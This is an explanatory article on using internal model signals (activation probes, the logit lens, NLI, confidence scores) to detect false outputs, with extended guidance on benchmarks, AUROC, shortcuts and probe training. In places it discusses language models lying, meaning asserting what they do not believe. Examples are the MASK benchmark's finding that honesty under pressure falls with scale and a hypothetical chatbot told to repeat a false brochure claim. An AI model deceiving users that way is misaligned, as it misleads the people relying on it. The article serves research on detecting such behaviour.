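# Internal signals as truth detectors for language models: negative results for activations, the logit lens, natural language inference and confidence

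## What a truth detector is asked to do

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones. A truth detector is a program meant to tell the two apart, usually by giving each output a score for how likely it is to be false. Some detectors look claims up in outside sources. Others use signals that the model produces while generating its output, on the theory that the model's computation can contain the information that a sentence is false even when the model outputs that sentence.

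Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran an influential early test of this theory in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They fed true and false sentences to two language models, recorded the numbers each model computed while processing them, and trained a small classifier on those numbers. On topics absent from its training data, the classifier's accuracy averaged 71% to 83%, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Other groups have since had similar success on some tests and none on others. Interpreting the failures requires some background, partly because researchers have used the same name for detectors of several different things.

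### From text to activations to the next word

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Every layer then adds to that list. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms the list at its own position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the running total as a residual stream, since each layer reads from it and adds to it:

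activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + feed-forward output

An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can depend on the whole text. Many detectors use that activation for this reason.

To choose the next token, the model takes the last token's activation after the final layer, rescales it, and multiplies it by a table of learned numbers called the unembedding matrix. The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With only two tokens in the vocabulary and scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. The model picks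 a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Even a small model computes tens of thousands of numbers before it answers. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, activations of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. For the last token of each question, the model produces about 59,000 activation values, including those that enter the first layer, before it writes any of its answer. None of these values is labelled, so if some pattern among them correlates with truth, the detector's builder has to find it.

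Nothing in the procedure checks facts, and a model can choose a word that leaves few true ways to finish the sentence. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the". "Smallest" is a plausible next word because Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but few true endings remain after it. GPT-4 completed the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which is false. They argue for looking inside the model because text that follows a falsehood tends to differ from text that follows a truth (it may contain a correction instead of a further detail, for example), so information about truth can help a model predict text. That makes an internal trace of truth plausible, but it leaves open how general the trace is and whether a classifier would find it or only something correlated with it.

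### Five targets

Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot on a language model. The company gives the model a brochure that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and instructs it never to contradict the brochure. When a customer asks what the capital is, the model answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with a probability of 97% on the token "Sydney". When someone asks the same model in neutral words, without the brochure or the instruction, it answers Canberra every time.

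The output is false, and the model does not believe it in any sense that its other answers would support. Yet the brochure backs it fully and the model shows no sign of uncertainty. A detector of falsehoods ought to give this output a high score. A detector of unsupported claims ought to give it a low one, and so ought a detector of uncertainty, and all of them would be working properly. Two other possible outputs split the targets differently:

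| Output | Is the statement true? | Is the answer correct? | Does the model believe it? | Does the brochure support it? | Is the model uncertain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | no | no | no | yes | no |
| "Sydney is Australia's largest city." | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| "Canberra, though I am not sure." | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

**Truth of a statement** depends on the sentence and the world, not on any model. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset is an example. They took facts from tables ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made false versions by swapping in a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). The full set has 6,084 sentences, including some general science facts from ChatGPT. They use "lying" in their title and write about what the model "believes", but they label only whether each sentence is true. This conflation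 is common. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) explicitly uses "lie" for any falsehood, with no intention implied.

**Correctness of the model's own answer** depends on the question as well. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. It answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. For example, it confidently named another actor when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, which went to Rod Steiger. A different model would have produced a different split, so these labels reflect the model's performance and the difficulty of the questions as well as the facts. A detector can therefore do fairly well by recognising hard questions.

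**Belief** is the hardest of the five to define, because there is no agreement on whether language models have beliefs in the human sense. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) provisionally define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. They ask the model three times in neutral words, add two indirect questions if the original is yes-or-no, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. They define lying as making a statement that differs from the belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it, and inaccuracy as holding a belief that differs from the facts. They leave out prompts that present new evidence, because evidence might change the belief itself. Similarly, in the Sydney example, a model that had come to trust the brochure would be mistaken rather than lying.

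People can also be honest and wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of a paranoid man who reports a bribe that he sincerely believes in but that does not exist. Ren and colleagues measured both accuracy and honesty in 27 language models. Accuracy rose with the amount of computing used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). A benchmark of factual accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for a benchmark of honesty, and a detector that does well on one may be useless on the other.

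**Support by a supplied document** is the relevant standard when a model summarises an article or answers from a company's files. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, call this faithfulness, as opposed to factuality, and note that each can hold without the other. For example, a summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is unfaithful. The word "hallucination" covers both unfaithful and false statements, so two detectors described as finding hallucinations may detect different things.

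**Uncertainty** describes how the model's predictions spread over possible answers, or what it outputs about its own doubts. Many researchers treat it as a proxy for error. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating uncertainty. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that the two should be kept separate. Confusing them has practical effects. Seven uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average score, 0.61, to answers in which the model openly expressed doubt or ignorance, even though readers need a detector least when the answer itself warns them. Confident errors scored lower, averaging 0.54 when no rephrasing of the question could fix them and 0.43 when some rephrasing did.

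The right target depends on how the score will be used. The travel company may want to know whether its chatbot's answers match the brochure, while its customers may want to know whether the brochure is correct. Someone worried that a model deceives its users needs a detector that catches statements the model believes are false, and one that catches honest mistakes will be of little use.

### Four signals

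The most direct signal is the activations themselves. A probe is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that takes an activation as input and outputs a score for true or false. Training one often means finding a truth direction, along which true and false statements separate in activation space. *OpenHalDet* (2026) compared 16 detectors and found that methods using internal states had the highest performance ceiling, though results depended heavily on how each method modelled those states.

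The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a middle layer to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) describes the residual stream as a path where each point maps to next-word probabilities. If the top word changed from "Canberra" at layer 18 to "Sydney" at layer 28, a detector might treat the change as a warning. Middle layers are not always this easy to read. When models answer a two-option question, the top token in those layers is often an ordinary word rather than either option, according to *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026).

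Natural language inference (NLI) reads text rather than the model's internal signals. An NLI classifier takes two passages and classifies the first as entailing the second, contradicting it or being neutral towards it. Given the brochure and the answer "Sydney", it should return entailment, whether a model or a person wrote the answer. It belongs in the comparison because, if it works as well as reading the activations, nobody needs access to the model's internals. Some measures of confidence also use NLI. SelfCheckGPT, a widely used detector, samples several more answers to the same question and uses NLI to measure how far they contradict the original. This is slow. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) needed ten additional passes per prompt for it in *PARALLAX*, while Azaria and Mitchell's probe added about a tenth of a second.

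Confidence is any score of how sure the model is. It can come from token probabilities, from agreement between repeated answers, or from a percentage the model states when asked. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses another score, P(True). It asks the model a yes/no question about correctness and divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Calibration is the separate question of whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. An answer with a high score can also be wrong. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a model usually repeats falsehoods it absorbed in training with little uncertainty.

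### Scoring a detector with AUROC

Most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen false output higher than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half.

A detector might score three false outputs at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two true outputs at 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each false output with each true one gives six pairs, and the false output scores higher in all of them except 0.4 and 0.5. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the false output scores higher, which here is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector ranks outputs backwards, which is still useful if one knows this in advance.

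AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks outputs, so it does not determine which threshold to use. At a threshold of 0.45, the detector above catches two of the three false outputs and wrongly flags one of the two true ones. At the same rates, on 1,000 outputs of which 30 are false, it would catch 20 falsehoods and raise 485 false alarms, and its AUROC would still be 0.83. AUROC also differs from accuracy, the share of outputs that a detector classifies correctly, so Azaria and Mitchell's accuracies of 71% to 83% cannot be compared directly with AUROC figures from other studies.

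### Three kinds of negative result

The plainest negative result is performance at chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods on RAGTruth, a set of answers that models wrote from retrieved passages and human experts then checked. Every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The supervised probes failed even though they were trained on examples from RAGTruth, so the failure is unlikely to be explained by the dataset's labels measuring faithfulness to the passages rather than truth. Only 100 of the 500 answers were held out for testing, so the study could have missed a weak signal. The result also did not extend to HaluBench, another set of freely generated answers, where Azaria and Mitchell's method scored 0.91 in the same study.

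A detector can also work on the data it was trained on but fail on other data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on a single dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others, which is close to random. Training on several datasets together raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. Failure to transfer therefore does not prove that the activations lack a general signal, but a good score on one dataset is no evidence that a probe has found one.

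In the last kind, the detector does no better than a simpler signal, such as the wording of the question or the probabilities the model already outputs. This kind is the easiest to overlook because the detector's score can look excellent. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers as a detector in 12 models. On three multiple-choice knowledge tests, the detector did worse than the best score computed from the model's own output in all 36 combinations of model and test, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, it did better than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points.

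Activations may carry plenty of information about correctness even when adding them yields no gain, because the same information may be available more easily in the output. How large a gain has to be to matter depends partly on the effort needed to obtain it. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding hidden states to output-side information raised AUROC by between 0.0016 and 0.0596. All four gains were statistically significant, but the smallest would hardly justify building a probe. Gains also vary between models. Kazei's probes for correctness beat the best prediction from the question alone by at most about 3 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and by 21 to 25 points on Llama 3.2 3B, though the two models were tested on different sets of questions.

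## Building a test that a useless detector fails

A program can score well on many tests of truth detectors just by recognising hard questions, certain topics, long answers or the style of whoever wrote the false examples. A good test gives such a program an AUROC near 0.5. That depends on where the outputs come from, who labels them, how the builder splits them into training and test data, which baselines the builder compares with the detector, and which number the builder reports.

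### Prewritten statements or the model's own answers

Prewritten statements are easy to produce, and their labels are reliable because the builder makes each one true or false on purpose. Azaria and Mitchell's sentences are of this kind. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) argued that these sentences made a poor test. Swapping in random values had produced falsehoods like "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a language model would hardly ever write. Some facts were easier to judge because they had very few possible values (an element is normally solid, liquid or gas). The source tables also held obscure facts that the model may never have learned, in which case there is no reason to expect its activations to show whether a statement is true.

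They first reran the original experiment and got almost the same result: an average accuracy of 0.828, against 0.830 in the original, at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. Then they built harder sentences using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model's own next-word predictions. For each true sentence, they took these steps:

1. They put every other value of the same property into the same template, which gave a list of false candidates.
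2. They dropped the fact unless the true sentence was among the 10% of candidates with the lowest perplexity. Otherwise, they assumed, the model did not know it.
3. They kept only false candidates with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true sentence.
4. They drew one of these at random, favouring low perplexity.

Many of the resulting falsehoods were more probable than the matching truths, so a detector could no longer succeed by spotting odd sentences. For Llama 2, the filter reduced five topics from 5,472 sentences to 1,570. Probes trained on the old sentences had an accuracy of 0.74 on the new ones, and probes trained on the new ones reached 0.77. Accuracy stayed around 0.9 on cities but fell from 0.79 to about 0.6 on animals, where only 116 sentences were left. Implausible falsehoods had therefore inflated the earlier accuracy, but most of it remained after filtering.

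The probes were much less accurate when the models wrote the sentences themselves. Servedio and colleagues had each model answer questions ten times each from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. GPT-4o mini compared every answer with the reference answer, and they kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. At layer 16 of Llama 2, accuracy fell to 0.59, whether the probe had trained on the old sentences or on other quiz answers. Probes on the second model, OPT-6.7B, did no better, and tuning the decision threshold barely helped.

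Each question has about as many true answers as false ones, which makes the test demanding because a probe gains nothing by recognising hard questions. This balance also makes 0.59 a poor estimate of performance in ordinary use, where the model gets many questions right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers without a thorough human check, and random labelling errors push any detector's accuracy towards chance.

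Many benchmarks fall between these two kinds of data. According to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), most rely on false answers that a language model was asked to write. HaluEval has 35,000 of them from ChatGPT, and HaluBench used a similar method, while RAGTruth contains answers that models gave while doing ordinary tasks. Falsehoods written on request can differ from truths in their wording. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study, a text comparison with no access to the model reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. They disagree with the taxonomy about HaluBench, which they class as freely generated. If the taxonomy is right, the high score that Azaria and Mitchell's method achieved on HaluBench is weaker evidence about the mistakes a model makes without being asked to. Testing a detector of deliberate falsehood requires different data, in which the outputs contradict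 the model's own beliefs.

### Who decides what is false

Researchers can label a model's own answers only after the model generates them. Human annotation is slow, so many researchers compare each answer with a reference answer automatically. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, then combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this sequence covers. Researchers usually label an answer false if the score is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model gives a correct twenty-word sentence containing that word. The shared word makes up 5% of the answer and all of the reference, for a score of about 0.10, so the rule labels the correct answer false.

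*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) had three people judge 200 answers from Mistral 7B, deliberately including cases where ROUGE and a GPT-4o mini judge disagreed. People agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's "false" labels and 74% of the judge's. ROUGE would probably do better on a random sample, but the choice of labels clearly affects detectors' scores. A detector based on the perplexity of Mistral's answers to real Google queries had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE labels and 0.58 with the judge's. Some scores rose with the judge's labels, including the same detector's score with Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, which went from 0.73 to 0.79.

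Length explains part of this, because answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the 0.3 threshold, right or wrong. Any detector that responds to length therefore scores better against ROUGE labels. Repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers four times raised AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing the facts in them. A judge model is the better default, but a quarter of its "false" labels in this sample were mistaken, so people should check some of its labels.

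### Splitting training data from test data

A random split puts the same topics and types of question in the training and test sets. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) tests how much this helps a detector. Its classifier uses only the question's text, encoded by a separate model with just 22.7 million parameters, to predict whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for a probe on Llama's own activations.

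Llama's success rate varied widely between subject areas, so recognising the subject was nearly enough to predict whether it would answer correctly. Question type is another shortcut, because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and almost no open ones. When Seo and colleagues regrouped ParaRel so that no subject area appeared in both training and test data, the question-only classifier fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70. But the probe's lead grew from 6 points to 13, which is better evidence that Llama's activations contain information the question does not.

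The builder also needs a third portion of data for making choices during development, such as which layer to probe and where to set the threshold. Someone who tries 32 layers on the test set and reports the best one will get an inflated score from luck alone.

### Baselines

The simplest baseline gives every output the more common label. *HalluScan* (2026) notes that this baseline's accuracy equals that label's share of the data, while its AUROC is exactly 0.5. If 90% of answers are true, calling every answer true is 90% accurate.

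A text-only control is more demanding. The builder trains a classifier on the same examples and split but gives it only the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces the activations with weighted counts of every run of three to five characters. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) applied a similar control to well-known sets of true and false statements. The control scored near chance on most of them, but its accuracy was 0.97 to 0.99 on sentences comparing two numbers, because a sentence that puts a large number before "is larger than" is usually true. A probe's high accuracy on those sentences is therefore very weak evidence that it detects truth.

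The same control can also provide evidence in a probe's favour. When Garg trained the text-only classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 0.49. Published probes on two Llama 2 models, trained and tested on the same datasets, had reached 0.97. Wording cues from number comparisons don't help judge translations, so these probes must have picked up something other than wording. Transfer was much worse between two datasets that look almost alike. The text-only classifier trained on "larger than" sentences got every "smaller than" sentence wrong because the cue it had learned was reversed, and the published probes scored only 0.07 and 0.55.

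Answer length is a text-only control that takes one line of code. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the average length of several answers to the same question scored 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, using the judge's labels. Semantic entropy, an established measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning, scored 0.77 and 0.73.

Shuffling the labels tests for a different fault, which is that a probe trained on thousands of activation values and few examples can fit almost any labelling. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a measure called selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. In the simplest version of this control, the builder shuffles the training labels, retrains the probe and tests it on the true labels, where it should do no better than chance. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports such a check for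 a three-class task. Across 13 models, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.33 with shuffled ones. A shuffled-label score clearly above chance would have meant that test answers had leaked into training or that the scoring code had a bug. This control cannot expose a shortcut, because shuffling breaks the label's link to topic as well as its link to truth.

### One score for several tasks

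A leading result on RAGTruth depended on a shortcut of this kind. The dataset covers three tasks: answering questions from retrieved passages, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. ReDeEP had some of the best reported scores on it. This detector combines how strongly a model attends to the supplied text with how much its feed-forward blocks change the prediction. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, scored ReDeEP on each task separately. For Llama 2 7B, its AUROC was 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions, but 0.73 on all three together.

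An invented example shows how this can happen. Tasks A and B have 100 answers each, of which 70 are false in A and 20 in B. A detector gives every answer from A a score of 1 and every answer from B a score of 0. With half credit for ties, the pairs of false and true answers work out as follows:

| False answer from | True answer from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 70 × 80 = 5,600 | 5,600 |
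| B | A | 20 × 30 = 600 | 0 |
| A | A | 70 × 30 = 2,100 | 1,050 |
| B | B | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 800 |
| All | All | 9,900 | 7,450 |

The pooled AUROC is 7,450/9,900, or 0.75. Within each task every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

In RAGTruth, human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama 2 7B's business descriptions, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. It scored 0.71, about the same as two detectors trained on activations (0.70 and 0.71) and close to ReDeEP. A detector can easily learn this shortcut from activations. A linear probe on the last layer identified the business descriptions perfectly, perhaps because their prompts contain structured data. This is not a flaw in RAGTruth, whose creators reported results for each task.

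When Dubanowska and colleagues trained and tested simple linear probes on the same task, some signal remained, with scores between 0.64 and 0.69 at each probe's best layer. They also trained several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on Llama 2's answers to questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. There, every AUROC was close to chance, between 0.48 and 0.55. ReDeEP needs no training in the usual sense, but it has settings to tune, and these did not transfer either. On a third dataset, Dolly, it scored 0.62 with settings tuned there and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

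Part of the drop may come from the labels, because people labelled RAGTruth while a Llama 3 model judged the SQuAD answers. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained on one dataset at a time, and in *The Confidence Manifold* training on several together gave much better transfer. Dubanowska and colleagues do not claim a general detector is impossible, and suggest narrower definitions of hallucination might work better.

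Shuffling labels within each group shows how well a probe can score by recognising the group alone. In the invented example, task A would keep its 70 false labels and task B its 20, but on random answers. A probe trained on these labels could still learn to tell the tasks apart and would score about 0.75 on the pool, so a detector has to beat 0.75 to show that it detects more than the task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control to check whether probes only recognise how far a model has got in its reasoning. The probes beat the control by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone could not explain their scores.

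### From a score to an alarm

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common falsehoods are. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's outputs are false, and that a detector flags 80% of the false outputs and 10% of the true ones. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are false and 950 are true. The detector flags 40 false outputs and 95 true ones, so 40 of its 135 flags are correct, or about 30%. On a test set that is half true and half false, 89% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

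Accuracy is also misleading here, because this detector classifies 895 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, while a program that never raised an alarm would get 950 right. For 80% of its alarms to be correct while it still caught the same number of falsehoods, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1% of true outputs. The share of falsehoods caught at a fixed, low rate of false alarms is therefore more informative than accuracy for a detector meant for real use.

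Thresholds may also need resetting for new data. Azaria and Mitchell's probe had an accuracy of 0.62 on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7B with the default threshold of 0.5. Its accuracy rose to 0.71 with thresholds that were chosen on held-out sentences and averaged 0.87.

Small test sets make all these scores noisier. With 30 false and 70 true answers, a detector that guesses at random will score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of tests. Scoring each task or range of lengths separately makes the samples even smaller. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector that reads activations scored 0.87 on the longest tenth of answers, against 0.80 for a judge model. There were only 31 such answers, and the margins of error were 0.08 and 0.11, so the comparison was inconclusive.

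The bootstrap is the usual way to get a confidence interval. The builder draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. After perhaps 1,000 such draws, the interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the scores. If several answers come from the same question, the builder should draw whole questions rather than individual answers, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

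### Checklist

- Text-only control: train a classifier on the words alone, with the same split, and try answer length as well. The detector should beat both.
- Shuffled labels: retrain on shuffled labels and expect a score at chance. Then shuffle within each task, and expect the real detector to beat the result.
- Test data from a new source: use a dataset that played no part in training, in choosing the layer or in setting the threshold.
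- Scores within each task: report every task separately, with its share of false answers.
- Confidence intervals: give one for every score, and for the difference between the detector and its strongest baseline.

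## Training a probe on activations

Training a probe does not change the model. The builder first has to choose which activations to read, because a 32-layer model computes 640 of them for a twenty-token sentence, one for each token at each layer.

### Choosing the layer

Probes usually work best on middle layers. Early layers have processed little beyond the words themselves, and the last ones mostly help choose the next token. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers in each of their 32-layer models. For Llama 2 7B, average accuracy was 0.83 at layer 16, the earliest they tried, and fell steadily to 0.71 at the last layer. For OPT-6.7B, the best layer was 20 on prewritten sentences but 28 on sentences the model had written itself. They could not explain the difference. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, an earlier version of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi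 and colleagues (2026) found that the best layer was between 56% and 70% of the way through all five models they tested.

The best layer also depends on the task. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes almost perfectly separated sentences that put a city in the right country from those that didn't. Correct and incorrect sums became separable only at much later layers, presumably because the model has to work out the result first. But a high score at an early layer can mislead. Between layers 4 and 10, the city probe ranked negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") almost exactly backwards. This problem disappeared only in the middle layers.

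The simplest way to choose a layer is to train a probe at each one and compare the probes on validation data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids training so many probes by picking the layer with the highest ratio of variance in activations between the true and false groups to variance within them.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used patching to test which activations affect a model's answer. They asked Llama 2 13B to label a false statement, that Chicago is in Canada, and recorded how strongly it favoured "TRUE" over "FALSE". They then reran the prompt, replacing one activation with the matching one from a prompt about Toronto, for which the statement is true, and repeated this for each layer and token. Replacements pushed the answer towards "TRUE" in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end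 of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark probed the end of the statement, since activations there could summarise the whole claim without yet representing the answer.

A probe's builder can measure how much searching for the best layer inflates the probe's score. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) randomly swapped the true and false labels within 45 pairs of sentences and reran the entire search over layers, repeating both steps 200 times. With these randomized labels, the best layer scored 0.588 on average. With the real labels, it scored 0.938, far more than the search alone could produce.

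### Choosing the token

Probes on prewritten statements usually read the activations at the last token, and it helps if that token is a full stop. Vicidomini's pairs look like "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Both end in the same token, so any difference between the final activations must come from what the model computed about the earlier words. Without the full stop, the probe would be comparing the words "star" and "planet" as well as the claims. Before the first layer, where the model has only looked up each token's numbers, a detector should score exactly 0.5, but without the full stop the average across six models was 0.534. Marks and Tegmark noticed a similar effect when they read the final word instead of the punctuation. Statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether or not they were true.

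Generated answers are harder because they often continue past the part that matters. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, define the exact answer tokens as those whose modification would change the answer's correctness, whatever text follows. In practice, they had Mistral 7B Instruct extract the answer from each response, and then searched the response for it. Probes that read the last of these tokens had the highest AUROC:

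| Where the probe reads | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Probing the exact answer instead of the last token raised scores by 2 to 18 points. Part of this gain does not depend on activations, because a detector that used only the lowest logit among the generated tokens also improved on Mistral's TriviaQA answers, from 0.63 to 0.75, when Orgad and colleagues restricted it to the exact answer.

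A probe at the end of the question can only estimate how hard the question is for the model. If the model answers the question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, the probe gives both answers the same score.

Finding the exact answer takes an extra step, and a long response with twenty claims has no single exact answer. One alternative is to average the activations over all tokens in the response. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared several options and chose averaging because it transferred best between the paper's datasets.

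### Collecting labelled activations

After choosing a layer and token, the builder runs each example through the model and stores the activation at that layer and token with the example's label. For Llama 2 7B, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

The best training data is matched pairs of sentences, one true and one false. The two sentences share a subject and a template, so a probe can't use either the subject or the template to tell which one is true. Vicidomini makes the false sentence by changing a content word, because inserting "not" changes the activations in ways unrelated to truth. Both sentences in a pair have to go in the same set, either training or test.

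The number of examples depends on the method. Armstrong and colleagues needed only 50 labelled questions to estimate a direction, and doubling that number did not improve accuracy. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 sentences about cities, while Azaria and Mitchell trained on roughly 5,000 sentences at a time.

### Fitting the probe

Logistic regression is the standard method. It gives each number in the activation a weight, adds up the weighted numbers, and turns the total into a probability:

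p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *h* is the activation, *μ* is the average activation in the training data, and *w* is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting adjusts the weights step by step so that the probabilities match the labels better, with a large penalty for confident mistakes. Poulis and colleagues take 1,000 steps and treat the resulting *w* as the truth direction.

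Azaria and Mitchell's probe, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), is a small neural network. It passes the activation through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units before computing a probability:

a₁ = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), a₂ = ReLU(W₂a₁ + b₂), a₃ = ReLU(W₃a₂ + b₃), p(true) = σ(w · a₃ + b)

Each *W* is a table of weights, and each *b* is a constant or list of constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the network learn patterns that no single direction captures. But the network has about 1.09 million adjustable numbers, far more than there are training sentences. To check for memorisation, Azaria and Mitchell trained the network on shuffled labels. It matched 62.5% of those labels on its training data, compared with 86.4% of the real ones, so it could memorise some of the noise but far from all of it.

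The extra flexibility seems to matter little with better models. Bao and colleagues compared this network with three linear probes on eight Llama models, and the differences became negligible from Llama 2 13B Chat onwards.

The difference of means requires no step-by-step fitting. Marks and Tegmark call it mass-mean probing. The builder averages the true activations, averages the false ones, and subtracts:

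θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The true examples are (2, 1) and (3, 1), and the false ones are (0, 1) and (1, 3).

1. The true average is (2.5, 1) and the false average is (0.5, 2).
2. The direction is (2.5, 1) − (0.5, 2) = (2, −1).
3. The midpoint between the averages is (1.5, 1.5). Its score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, which serves as the threshold.
4. A new example at (2, 2) scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2. That is above 1.5, so the probe calls it true.

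Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means because logistic regression can miss the model's truth direction. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and another feature, such as topic, along a second direction that partly overlaps the first. Logistic regression will adjust its weights to cancel out the topic, which helps it classify similar data but tilts the weights away from the truth direction. The difference of means is unaffected by the other feature as long as that feature is equally common among true and false examples.

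When the test data resemble the training data, they deliberately make a similar correction. They multiply the direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which measures how the activations vary within each group. In the example, this changes the direction from (2, −1) to a multiple of (5, −3). The midpoint then scores 3 and the new example scores 4, so the probe still classifies the new example as true.

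The accuracy of a difference-of-means probe depends on which activations it subtracts. Armstrong and colleagues first subtracted the activations for questions with no answer from those for questions followed by the correct answer. The resulting direction mostly captured whether an answer was present. With Gemma 2 2B, it picked the right option in only 27.6% of multiple-choice science questions, close to guessing. Subtracting the activations for wrong answers instead raised this to 66.5%. With the same 50 training questions, logistic regression came within 2.1 points of the difference of means for every model and task.

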